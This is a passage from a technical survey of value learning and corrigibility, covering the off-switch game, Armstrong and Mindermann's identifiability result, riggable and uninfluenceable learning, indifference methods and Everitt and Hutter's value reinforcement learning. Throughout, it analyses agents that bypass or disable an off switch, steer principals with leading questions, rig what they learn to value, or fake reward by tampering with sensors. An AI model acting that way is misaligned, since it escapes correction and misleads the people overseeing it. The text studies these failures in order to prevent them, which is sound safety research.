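| Uniform from $-10$ to $90$ | $40$ | $40.5-41\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon<0.012$ |

In the second case Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice will like the hotel, and he books without asking if he expects more than about 1.2 percent of her answers to be misleading. He would still be willing to listen, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, hearing her answer and deciding for himself is worth 40, while obeying it is worth about 39.7.

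Rob's choice is reasonable if his initial beliefs are reasonable. Neth objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly, but correct initial beliefs about those preferences are probably just as hard to specify. He also questions whether real agents will be certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, since doing so exactly is computationally intractable. Without that certainty, an agent may rationally refuse free information.

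Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already examined a human who makes random mistakes. If the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'$ is the slope of that function, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows and as the human's decisions respond more strongly to the real utility. The last term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. A car that takes a toddler to preschool is quite sure of its task and has a very unreliable passenger, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

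A robot that is certain of $U_a$ defers only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that a robot must be uncertain to defer to a human whose rationality is limited. But designers cannot make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then not know which actions to propose. The argument for deference assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about $U_a$. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

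Even when the human is perfectly rational, the best assistant can sometimes bypass her if each knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether a piece of code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. On version 1, old code is worth 3 and new code $-5$, while on version 2 they are worth $-1$ and 5. If the assistant always asks, the human does best to approve only on version 2, for an average of $(-1+5)/4=1$. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$. Giving the human more information can even make the best assistant ask less often.

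### Why behavior and simplicity do not determine preferences

Every evidence rule so far depends on an assumption about how people turn their preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that an agent cannot learn both the preferences and how people act on them just by observing people and favoring simple explanations.

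They divide an explanation of behavior into a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, which is the best evidence observation could provide.

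Take a smoker who says that she wants to quit. A sensible explanation is that she does want to quit and that her planner gives too much weight to the next cigarette. Three degenerate pairs predict exactly the same behavior:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that $\pi$ selects, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does, including saying that she wants to quit |
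| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-1$ for the action that $\pi$ selects, 0 for any other | She always does what she least wants to do |

The proof compares program lengths. Take as a baseline the shortest program that produces any compatible pair. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs. If the added code takes at most $c$ bits, the shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the baseline, so a preference for simplicity cannot exclude the degenerate pairs.

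A sensible pair is probably much longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, an irrelevant number had a larger effect on what people would pay for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible planner would have to reproduce that difference. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even in the same person over time. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer, since anyone who could define "sensible" precisely would have nearly solved the problem. If they are right and the sensible pair takes 100 more bits to describe than a degenerate one, it would have about $2^{-100}$ of the weight.

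They do prove that every pair $(p,R)$ has a mirror image $(-p,-R)$ of similar length. In the mirror image, the smoker wants to go on smoking, and her planner works against whatever she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so her behavior is the same. The lengths can still differ by a few bits, and a ten-bit difference would mean odds of about a thousand to one in favor of the shorter pair. But the proof does not show which pair is shorter, and observing more of her behavior cannot change the odds.

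The result assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but only if they already knew the right pair. Counting running time as well as program length does not appear to help either, since the degenerate pairs take little longer to run than the policy itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves value learning possible if the agent starts with some assumptions about people. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. A designer could build in a few such *normative assumptions*, for instance that people are roughly rational or that they usually answer simple questions sincerely, and let the agent learn the rest. Noisy rationality and the human policies in the off-switch game are assumptions of this kind.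 If the assumptions are wrong, more behavioral data will not correct them.

Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a strong hand, deciding to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her calculations differ in the two cases, though her action is the same. The theorem does not cover evidence about such calculations, but to use it the agent would have to know which processes in Alice's brain represent her chances of winning, much as it had to find the water level in a learned model of the tank.

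### When the true utility function is not in the pool

The probabilities in Dewey's formula add up to 1 across the pool even if every candidate is wrong. Suppose the principal likes coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, but the pool contains only "always wants coffee" and "always wants tea". The assistant watches him make tea on ten afternoons. With $\beta=1$, each cup multiplies the odds in favor of tea by $e$, so the odds rise from 1:2 to about 11,000:1. The next morning the assistant brings tea without asking, because asking would lower its score by 0.1 and the answer would raise its expected score by less than 0.0001. If the evidence rule assumed perfect rationality, seeing him make coffee one morning and tea one afternoon would rule out both candidates and leave the assistant with no belief about what he wants.

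Deference can fail in the same way. The off-switch result gives the robot a strict reason to wait only if the proposed action has negative value under some candidates. Suppose its value is between 10 and 50 under every candidate, with an average of 30. Asking a human who errs 1 percent of the time is then worth 29.7, less than the 30 from acting, so the robot acts without asking. If she presses the switch anyway, the robot has to treat this as a mistake, since the action has positive value under every candidate.

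A designer can enlarge the pool, even to include every computable utility function. The pool is then much more likely to contain the true function, but the evidence rule has to distinguish between far more candidates, including many that fit the same behavior. The designer can also check whether any candidate predicts people's behavior well. Over ten mornings and ten afternoons, "always wants tea" predicts about 15 cups of tea and "always wants coffee" about 5, but the assistant would see 10 cups of tea. That would be a reason to distrust the pool and go back to asking. Ten afternoons of tea would not raise the same suspicion, so the check works only if the agent has seen people in situations where the missing candidate's predictions differ from those of the candidates in the pool.

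## Preventing the agent from steering what it learns to value

A value learner collects evidence about its goal while it acts, so it could choose actions because of the conclusions they will lead it to. Dewey remarked in a footnote to his 2011 proposal that the agent cannot purposely raise the probability of any candidate utility function if the candidates' probabilities obey the axioms of probability. This is true of some value learners, but it requires an assumption beyond the axioms.

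### What the footnote assumes

Let $P(h\mid\pi)$ be the probability of the complete history $h$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The final probability of candidate $U$ that the agent should expect is

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,P(U\mid h)=\sum_h P(U,h\mid\pi)=P(U\mid\pi)=P(U)$$

Every step up to $P(U\mid\pi)$ follows from the axioms. The last equality holds only if the agent's policy has no effect on which candidate is right. This assumption is reasonable if the principal already has a definite preference and the agent only learns what it is. The agent's beliefs may then change a great deal, but it cannot predict in which direction.

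Dewey's formula does not guarantee the last equality, because the designers write the evidence rule $P(U\mid h)$ separately from the agent's predictions $\xi$. Their product is a valid joint distribution, but it may make the right candidate utility function depend on the agent's actions.

Suppose the drinks assistant from the previous section has a faulty kettle, so its attempts to make tea fail half the time. The assistant still assigns probability 2/3 to "wants coffee", and asking still lowers utility by 0.1. The principal answers a neutral question truthfully. If asked a leading question such as "Coffee as usual?", he always says yes if he wants coffee and says yes with probability 0.85 if he wants tea, so the overall probability of a yes is 0.95.

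| Plan | Value if the assistant takes answers literally | Value if it updates by Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee at once | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ask the neutral question | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Ask the leading question | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The literal-minded assistant asks the leading question, which raises the expected probability of "wants coffee" from 0.67 to 0.95. The Bayesian assistant knows that a yes is weak evidence, so it would assign "wants coffee" a probability of 0.70 after a yes and 0 after a no. Since $0.95\cdot0.70\approx0.67$, the leading question doesn't change its expected probability.

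The Bayesian assistant needs a correct model of how people respond to leading questions and every other kind of pressure it could apply. Even a good evidence rule may become exploitable, because it stays as the designers wrote it while the predictions in $\xi$ improve with experience. The agent may then discover a way of asking that sways people more than the rule accounts for.

*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a quick test for such gaps, which is to work out whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would have positive expected utility for the agent. The literal-minded assistant would press it to make the principal say "coffee", and would then value a cup of coffee at 1. A Bayesian assistant that understood the button would learn nothing from an answer it had caused itself, so it would still value the coffee at 0.67.

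### Easy goals and hard goals

Armstrong used a thought experiment he called "Cake or Death" to examine an agent's incentive to learn an easy goal. The agent assigns equal probability to two candidate utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which candidate is right.

| How the agent scores the future | What it expects to hear | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
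|---|---|---|---|
| By the values it has now | Either answer, equally likely | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then | Either answer, equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then | "Cake", for certain | 1 | 1.5 |

As with the drinks assistant, an agent that scores the future by its present values has no reason to ask, since one cake is worth only 0.5 to it and three deaths are worth 1.5. Scoring by future values fixes this but creates another problem if the agent can foresee that the answer will be "cake". Asking would then leave it with a goal on which it can score only 1, so it doesn't ask, and causes three deaths for a score of 1.5. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would score 3, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear the answer it already expects.

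The fault is that the agent knows what it would conclude and yet has not concluded it. Armstrong's remedy is to require that, for every candidate $U$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{later}}(U)\mid a]=P_{\text{now}}(U)$$

He calls this conservation of expected ethics, after the rule that Bayesian agents cannot expect evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. This condition makes Dewey's claim something the designer has to enforce. An agent that expected to hear "cake" would already value only cake, so it could not avoid that goal by keeping quiet.

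An agent that meets this condition can still have an incentive to avoid information about its values. Suppose it will be able to make either three of one thing or one of the other, with cake and death as the two options, and will learn which is easier before it acts. Without further information about its values, it would make three of the easier one, for an expected utility of 1.5. If a reliable source is about to say that the right goal is the harder one, listening would reduce the agent's expected utility to 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet the statement favors neither cake nor death, and the expected probability of each stays at 0.5 throughout.

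Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover probabilities that are conditional on any fact $f$. In slightly expanded notation, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{later}}(U\mid f)\mid a,f]=P_{\text{now}}(U\mid f)$$

If $f$ is "cake is easy", the source's statement would reduce the conditional probability of the cake goal from 0.5 to 0. An agent that foresees the statement must already have made this change, so it gains nothing by not listening. Armstrong was unsure how to build such an agent and whether the stronger condition is too strict. The condition also leaves the agent with no interest in its values beyond their use in making decisions. A designer could add a motive to seek them out, but that would again give the agent a reason to steer what it learns. It might, for example, avoid someone likely to contradict what it had already learned.

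### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turned these conditions into general definitions. Its reward functions assign a number to a complete history, so they play the same role as Dewey's candidate utility functions.

Let $e(h_n)=\sum_U P(U\mid h_n)\,U$ be the average of the candidates after the complete history $h_n$, weighted by their probabilities. A learning process is *unriggable* if, from any history $h_m$ so far, the expected average

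$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. If some policy changes it, the process is *riggable*. A process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to learning facts about the environment. For each possible environment $\mu$, there must be fixed probabilities $P(U\mid\mu)$ such that

$$P(U\mid h_n)=\sum_\mu P(U\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

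| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

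If the parents agree, the right career is already fixed, and asking either parent reveals it. If they disagree and the child knows each parent's opinion, the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. The case is harder to classify if the parents' answers are independent, because the child cannot favor either career by choosing whom to ask. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking after asking the mother and of medicine after asking the father. The first requires banking to be right with probability 1 in this environment, and the second requires probability 0. No fixed $P(U\mid\mu)$ satisfies both, so the choice of parent still influences the goal.

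An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because beliefs about the environment do not shift in expectation. However, an agent with an unriggable process can still behave badly. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess agent that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and whose goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal becomes for its opponent to win. Each color is equally likely to be the one it wants to win whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent wins 60 percent of its games when it tries to win and can lose 99 percent on purpose, swapping the goals raises its expected score from 0.6 to 0.99.

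A partial converse also holds. If the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected averages, and so the same optimal behavior. For the child with independent parents, the counterpart's goal is $\tfrac32U_B-\tfrac12U_D$ if both would say "banker", $\tfrac32U_D-\tfrac12U_B$ if both would say "doctor", and an even mixture of $U_B$ and $U_D$ if they disagree. After the mother says "banker", the goals in the two remaining environments average to $U_B$.

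Despite this equivalence, a designer still needs the right $P(U\mid\mu)$, not just any that fits the definition. The constructed process may involve goals that nobody proposed and environments that cannot exist, such as ones where the agent's choice changes what the parents have already written down. The equivalence also covers the chess agent, so some uninfluenceable process leads to the same deliberate losses.

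### Losing by every candidate's standard

Rigging can make an agent act against all its possible goals at once. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Banking is the easier goal and brings 10 points, while medicine brings 1. Asking the mother costs 1 point under either goal.

| Action | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Score under the goal the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
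| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both goals, but the child asks the mother, because her answer brings the goal with the larger numbers.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy when another is certain to do better under every candidate. If it did, each candidate would have a threshold score that the other policy always exceeds and the agent's policy never reaches. Since the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average mixture of candidates, and so in effect to the same average threshold. The other policy would therefore have a higher expected score, which contradicts the assumption that the agent chose the best one.

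The theorem for riggable processes allows that a particular riggable agent may never sacrifice anything. It guarantees only that the agent's candidate goals can always be replaced, through a mapping that preserves weighted averages, with others under which its best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy, whichever of the new goals is used. The flaw is in how the agent learns, and whether it causes harm depends on which goals the designer puts in.

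### Learning what the evidence would have been

The repair in the 2020 paper makes any learning process uninfluenceable by asking what the agent would have concluded had it followed a fixed default policy $\pi_0$:

$$P(U\mid\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(U\mid h_n)$$

For each environment, the designer applies the original evidence rule to the histories that the default policy would have produced there. The agent's real experience then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a goal written in an envelope. An agent that has to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own goal. If it instead has to maximize what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on, anything it writes and puts there is not evidence about that goal.

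They tested the idea with Q-learning in a grid of twelve squares. The father is one step west of the agent and the mother two steps east. Money lies one step north and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn carries a penalty of 0.1, and an agent that has asked nobody pursues an even mixture of the two goals. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so the right goal is the one she would name.

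| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own estimate | Value under the right goal | Value for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
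| The same answer, not known in advance | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its evidence rule accepts only an answer it has heard, so it wastes four turns on the visit. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking, like the agent in "Cake or Death". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the right object in both cases. When the answers are independent, it walks farther to reach the only informative parent, which lowers its average score by 0.2.

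The experiment is small, and the right parent is fixed by definition. A designer has to decide which parent is right and choose a default policy $\pi_0$ that would produce good evidence. If the agent asked nobody under $\pi_0$, it would have nothing to learn. The agent also needs a model of the environment good enough to predict what people would have said in a situation that never happened. Armstrong and colleagues note that the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". A process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

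A designer could also remove rigging by adding a correction to the learned goal after each action. Suppose one action makes "serve coffee" the goal, while another sets the goal by a coin flip, with heads for coffee and tails for tea. If the first action is the default, the corrected goal after heads is one and a half times the coffee goal minus half the tea goal. The agent can no longer rig the process, but after heads it has a reason to prevent people from getting tea.

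### Keeping people in control

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives out wristbands at a concert and later works at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot judges a visitor's age correctly two-thirds of the time. It loses 1 point if it asks for ID. Human staff check one visitor in a hundred and correct any mistake, and the robot loses 1 point for each correction. At the bar, it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Giving wristbands only to visitors who look adult is worth about 0.50 points per visitor, while giving them to everyone is worth 0.99, so the robot gives one to every visitor.

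With a counterfactual rule, the robot earns the point if the visitor *would* have had a wristband under a default policy of always checking ID. That is true of all adults and nobody else, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes to be adults. The default policy would itself earn an average of −1, but it does not have to be a good one because the robot never has to carry it out.

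However, people can no longer direct the robot through what actually happens. If a guard took the wristband from an adult who was too drunk, the robot would keep serving them, because an ID check at the door would have produced a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore offer an alternative that uses real events outside the robot's control. The robot gains or loses points at the bar only for visitors whose ID the staff have checked, depending on whether the ID was valid. Because it can never rule out that a visitor has been checked, it treats every visitor as if they had been. If it could identify unchecked visitors, it would have nothing to gain or lose by how it served them.

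### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

Armstrong's 2015 paper also proposes a method that does without probabilities for the candidates. The agent maximizes one utility function $u$ until a signal tells it to switch to another function, $v$. The signal passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. Write $u\to v$ for the case in which the signal gets through and $u\to u$ for the case in which the device blocks it. After a switch, the agent maximizes

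$$v-\mathbb{E}[v\mid u\to v]+\mathbb{E}[u\mid u\to u]$$

The subtracted term cancels what the agent could expect to gain from its new goal, and the added term gives it what it would have expected under the old one. Both terms are constant by the time of the switch, so they do not affect what the agent does afterwards. Armstrong proves that the agent maximizes only $u$ before the switch and only $v$ after it, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch.

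Suppose an assistant currently counts cups of coffee, and its principal may soon tell it to count cups of tea.

| What the assistant does before the switch | Expected coffee without a switch | Expected tea after a switch | Expected value of a switch with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 10 | 4 | $4-4+10=10$ |
| Stocks up on tea at no cost | 10 | 7 | $7-7+10=10$ |
| Spends the tea money on coffee | 11 | 0 | $0-0+11=11$ |

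In each row, a switch is worth exactly as much as no switch, so the assistant leaves the signal alone. But it also spends the tea money, since one more cup of coffee outweighs any amount of tea it could have made later. Armstrong accepts this as a necessary consequence of indifference. Indifference also removes the assistant's incentive to find out what its next goal will be, and that incentive was the main attraction of a value learner.

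The method requires comparatively little of the designer, who must define the signal but does not have to understand $u$ in detail. However, the expectations may not exist if the agent can produce unlimited utility. The agent also has no reason to preserve the machinery that delivers the signal, or to install it in agents it builds. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the compensation is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new goal, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the compensation.

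### When the agent changes what people want

Conservation of expected ethics and uninfluenceable learning both work best when the principal's preference is a fact the agent cannot change. But a real assistant that brings coffee every day may give its principal a taste for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this situation with a person whose reward function can change in response to what an AI system does. The same event may then be good by one of the person's reward functions and bad by another. The paper compares eight notions of alignment for such cases and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

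The drinks assistant shows why it is hard to choose between them. If the assistant scores every cup by the principal's original taste, it keeps bringing tea even after he has come to prefer coffee. If it scores by the taste he ends up with, it has a reason to get him used to coffee when the kettle is faulty. If it is forbidden to influence his taste at all, it may be unable to bring him either drink, because either could influence his taste.

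## Treating reward as evidence about utility

Reward makes a goal easy to communicate, and a utility function over states of the world removes the motive to fake the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning (VRL) in 2016 to combine these advantages. The principal still gives a reward after seeing the result, but the agent treats it as evidence about the principal's utility function. A restriction on the agent's actions, closely related to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, removes the gain from faking that evidence.

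### Two beliefs about one reward

The model covers a single action and a single reward. The agent takes an action $a$, which leads to a state $s$ of the world. The state includes the condition of the agent's own sensors. The principal has a true utility function $u^*$, observes the state and gives the *inner reward* $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent never sees this number. It receives the *observed reward*

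$$r=d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ is the delusion function of state $s$, which leaves the reward unchanged if the sensor is intact.

The agent holds two separate beliefs. The belief $B$ predicts what will happen: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there. Any reinforcement learner that plans with a model of the world needs something similar. The belief $C$ is about what the principal wants. The designers supply a pool of candidate utility functions with a prior probability $C(u)$ for each. Every candidate predicts exactly one inner reward in each state, so the probability of a reward under $C$ is the combined prior of the candidates that predict it:

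$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u:\,u(s)=r}C(u)$$

After observing $r$ in state $s$, the agent updates $C$ by Bayes' theorem. The probability of each candidate that predicted a different reward drops to zero. The others keep their relative weights, so each has the new probability $C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)/C(r\mid s)$.

This update treats the observed reward as if it were the inner one, so the two beliefs, $B$ and $C$, can assign different probabilities to the same reward. Suppose the agent has no idea which chess positions count as wins but knows that its sensor is stuck at 1. Then $B$ gives an observed reward of 1 a probability of 1, while $C$ gives it 1/3 if there are three equally likely rewards. Everitt and Hutter use this difference as a sign of wireheading.

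### Why learning from reward is not enough

The VRL value of an action is the utility that the agent expects the resulting state to have, judged by what it will believe after seeing the reward:

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_C[\,u(s)\mid s,r\,]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_C[\,u(s)\mid s,r\,]$ is the average score that the candidates give to state $s$, weighted by their probabilities after the reward $r$.

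An agent that simply maximizes $V(a)$ behaves exactly like a reward maximizer. The proof evaluates this average:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_C[\,u(s)\mid s,r\,]&=\sum_{u:\,u(s)=r}\frac{C(u)}{C(r\mid s)}\,u(s)\\
&=r\cdot\frac{\sum_{u:\,u(s)=r}C(u)}{C(r\mid s)}=r\\
\text{so}\quad V(a)&=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r
\end{aligned}$$

After a reward of 1, every remaining candidate utility function assigns the state a value of 1, so their average is also 1. An agent that rewires its sensor to show 1 will therefore conclude that the principal likes the resulting state.

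The proof divides by $C(r\mid s)$, so it requires at least one candidate that predicts the observed reward. If no candidate does, the agent has no defined belief about the principal's goal.

### Restricting the agent to consistent actions

Everitt and Hutter call an action *consistency-preserving* if $B$ and $C$ agree about the reward in every state the action may lead to. For all rewards $r$,

$$B(s\mid a)>0\;\Longrightarrow\;B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

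Their proposed agent, CP-VRL, takes the action with the highest VRL value among those that meet this condition. For any such action, the probability of a candidate after the reward is, on average, its prior probability:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_{r:\,u(s)=r}C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)$$

The last step works because $u$ predicts exactly one reward in state $s$, so only one term is left. Substituting this into the value gives the no-wireheading theorem:

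$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. The agent now ranks its permitted actions as if it had the utility function $\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$ from the start, and it gains nothing by changing what the sensor shows.

The agent can still learn, because the equation fixes only the average over the rewards it might see. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but what you see inside should. Wireheading would be like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

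The condition is attractive in practice because designers only need to query two probabilities and compare them. They don't have to list the actions that would corrupt the sensor, or find the sensor inside a model they may be unable to read. However, the theory assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is intact, and that at least one action is consistency-preserving.

### A chess player that loses on purpose

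In Everitt and Hutter's worked example, the possible rewards are $-1$, 0 and 1. The agent can lose the game or bring about a neutral outcome, which can be thought of as a draw. It can also choose any delusion function for its sensor. There are two candidate utility functions, and the first is the true one.

| Candidate | Prior | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$: losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | $-1$ |
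| $u_2$: losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The unconstrained agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1. Only $u_2$ predicts a reward of 1 after a loss, so the probability of $u_2$ rises from 1/3 to 1. The loss is worth 1 under $u_2$, while a draw is worth 0 under both candidates, so the agent prefers to lose.

A plain reward maximizer could have fixed the sensor at 1 and drawn the game. The value learner has a reason to lose, because it needs a state in which some candidate utility function can explain the faked reward, and neither candidate fits a reward of 1 after a draw.

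For CP-VRL, fixing the sensor at 1 and losing is not a permitted action. The probability of observing a reward of 1 would be 1 under $B$ but only 1/3 under $C$. With an intact sensor, both beliefs give $-1$ a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3, so an honest loss is permitted. Its value is

$$\tfrac23\cdot(-1)+\tfrac13\cdot 1=-\tfrac13$$

A draw is still worth 0, so the agent avoids losing. If it did lose honestly, it would learn from the reward which candidate was right.

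### Two delusions that fail the condition

Everitt and Hutter also say that two delusions are consistency-preserving in this example, whether the agent draws or loses, because both preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for the two candidates. One delusion makes the sensor always report 0, and the other swaps $-1$ and 1. Both satisfy the condition after a draw, because the reward is 0 with or without them, but neither does after a loss. The belief $C$ then gives the rewards $-1$, 0 and 1 the probabilities 2/3, 0 and 1/3, which match $B$ only if the sensor is intact.

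| Sensor after a loss | $B(-1)$ | $B(0)$ | $B(1)$ | Same as $C$? | Expected observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Yes | $-1/3$ |
| Always reports 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Swaps $-1$ and 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | No | $1/3$ |
| Always reports 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | 1 |

The error matters because allowing the swap would bring wireheading back. An agent that lost with a swapped sensor would see a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and then be certain of $u_2$. The expected probability of $u_2$ would rise from 1/3 to 2/3, and the loss would be worth $1/3$, not the paper's $-1/3$. Since a draw is worth 0, the agent would again lose on purpose. With the sensor stuck at 0, the value of a loss is undefined, because no candidate predicts a reward of 0 there.

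The example's conclusion still holds, because an agent that applies the definition rejects both delusions after a loss. But a designer who followed the informal explanation and checked for a condition weaker than equality could build an agent that wireheads.

The swap would pass the consistency test if the two candidate utility functions were equally likely. Whether or not the sensor was swapped, it would then show $-1$ or 1 with equal probability, and a loss would have an expected utility of 0. The theorem holds here, so the agent has no reason to choose the swap. If it made the swap anyway, the principal would give $-1$ for the loss, but the agent would see 1 and become certain of $u_2$, which is the wrong utility function. Consistency therefore removes the gain from false evidence, but it does not guarantee that the evidence is true.

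### What honest learning is worth

In the one-step model, the agent never gets to use what it learns. The benefit appears only if it can act again. Suppose the chess agent will play $N$ more games after the first. It can lose the first game honestly, for an expected utility of $-1/3$, and find out which candidate is right. With probability 1/3 the answer is $u_2$, and the agent can lose all $N$ remaining games for a utility of 1 each. Otherwise, it draws them for 0. The whole plan is worth

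$$-\tfrac13+\tfrac{N}{3}=\tfrac{N-1}{3}$$

With four more games to follow, losing the first game as an experiment is worth 1, while drawing every game is worth 0. The agent would therefore lose the first game, although it thinks the principal probably dislikes losing. A sensor stuck at 0 would be useless to the agent because it would not show whether the principal dislikes losing. More generally, changing a signal can never make it more informative, so Everitt and Hutter expect the agent to prefer an intact sensor.

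CP-VRL scores each future by the beliefs it will have in that future, which avoids two problems with a simpler design that the theorem might suggest. The simpler agent would maximize $\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$ directly and update $C$ after each reward. Because it would score later games by its present beliefs, it would see no benefit in the experiment. It might even remove its own ability to learn, like the realistic agent that protects its goal from edits.

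### Where a consistent prior comes from

The designers cannot choose just any prior $C(u)$, since it has to agree with $B$ wherever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving it from $B$. The designers first find a few states in which they are sure that the sensor is working, for instance by running or simulating the agent in situations they control. Each of these trusted states then gives them one equation for every possible reward $r_i$:

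$$B(r_i\mid s)=\sum_{j:\,u_j(s)=r_i}C(u_j)$$

The left side comes from the agent's model, and the designers solve for the unknown priors on the right. In the chess example, one honest loss is enough to find them. The agent expects a reward of $-1$ with probability 2/3, and only $u_1$ predicts that reward, so $C(u_1)=2/3$. A draw would not help, since both candidates predict 0. The number of trusted states must be at least the number of candidates divided by the number of rewards, and it will be higher if the candidates often predict the same reward.

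Trusting the wrong state can do a lot of damage. Suppose the designers trust a losing state in which the sensor actually swaps $-1$ and 1. The model gives $-1$ a probability of 1/3 there, so they calculate $C(u_1)=1/3$ and $C(u_2)=2/3$. An accurately reported loss now fails the comparison, while a loss with a swapped sensor passes and is worth $1/3$, so the agent loses on purpose. The theorem still holds, but the prior in its formula is wrong.

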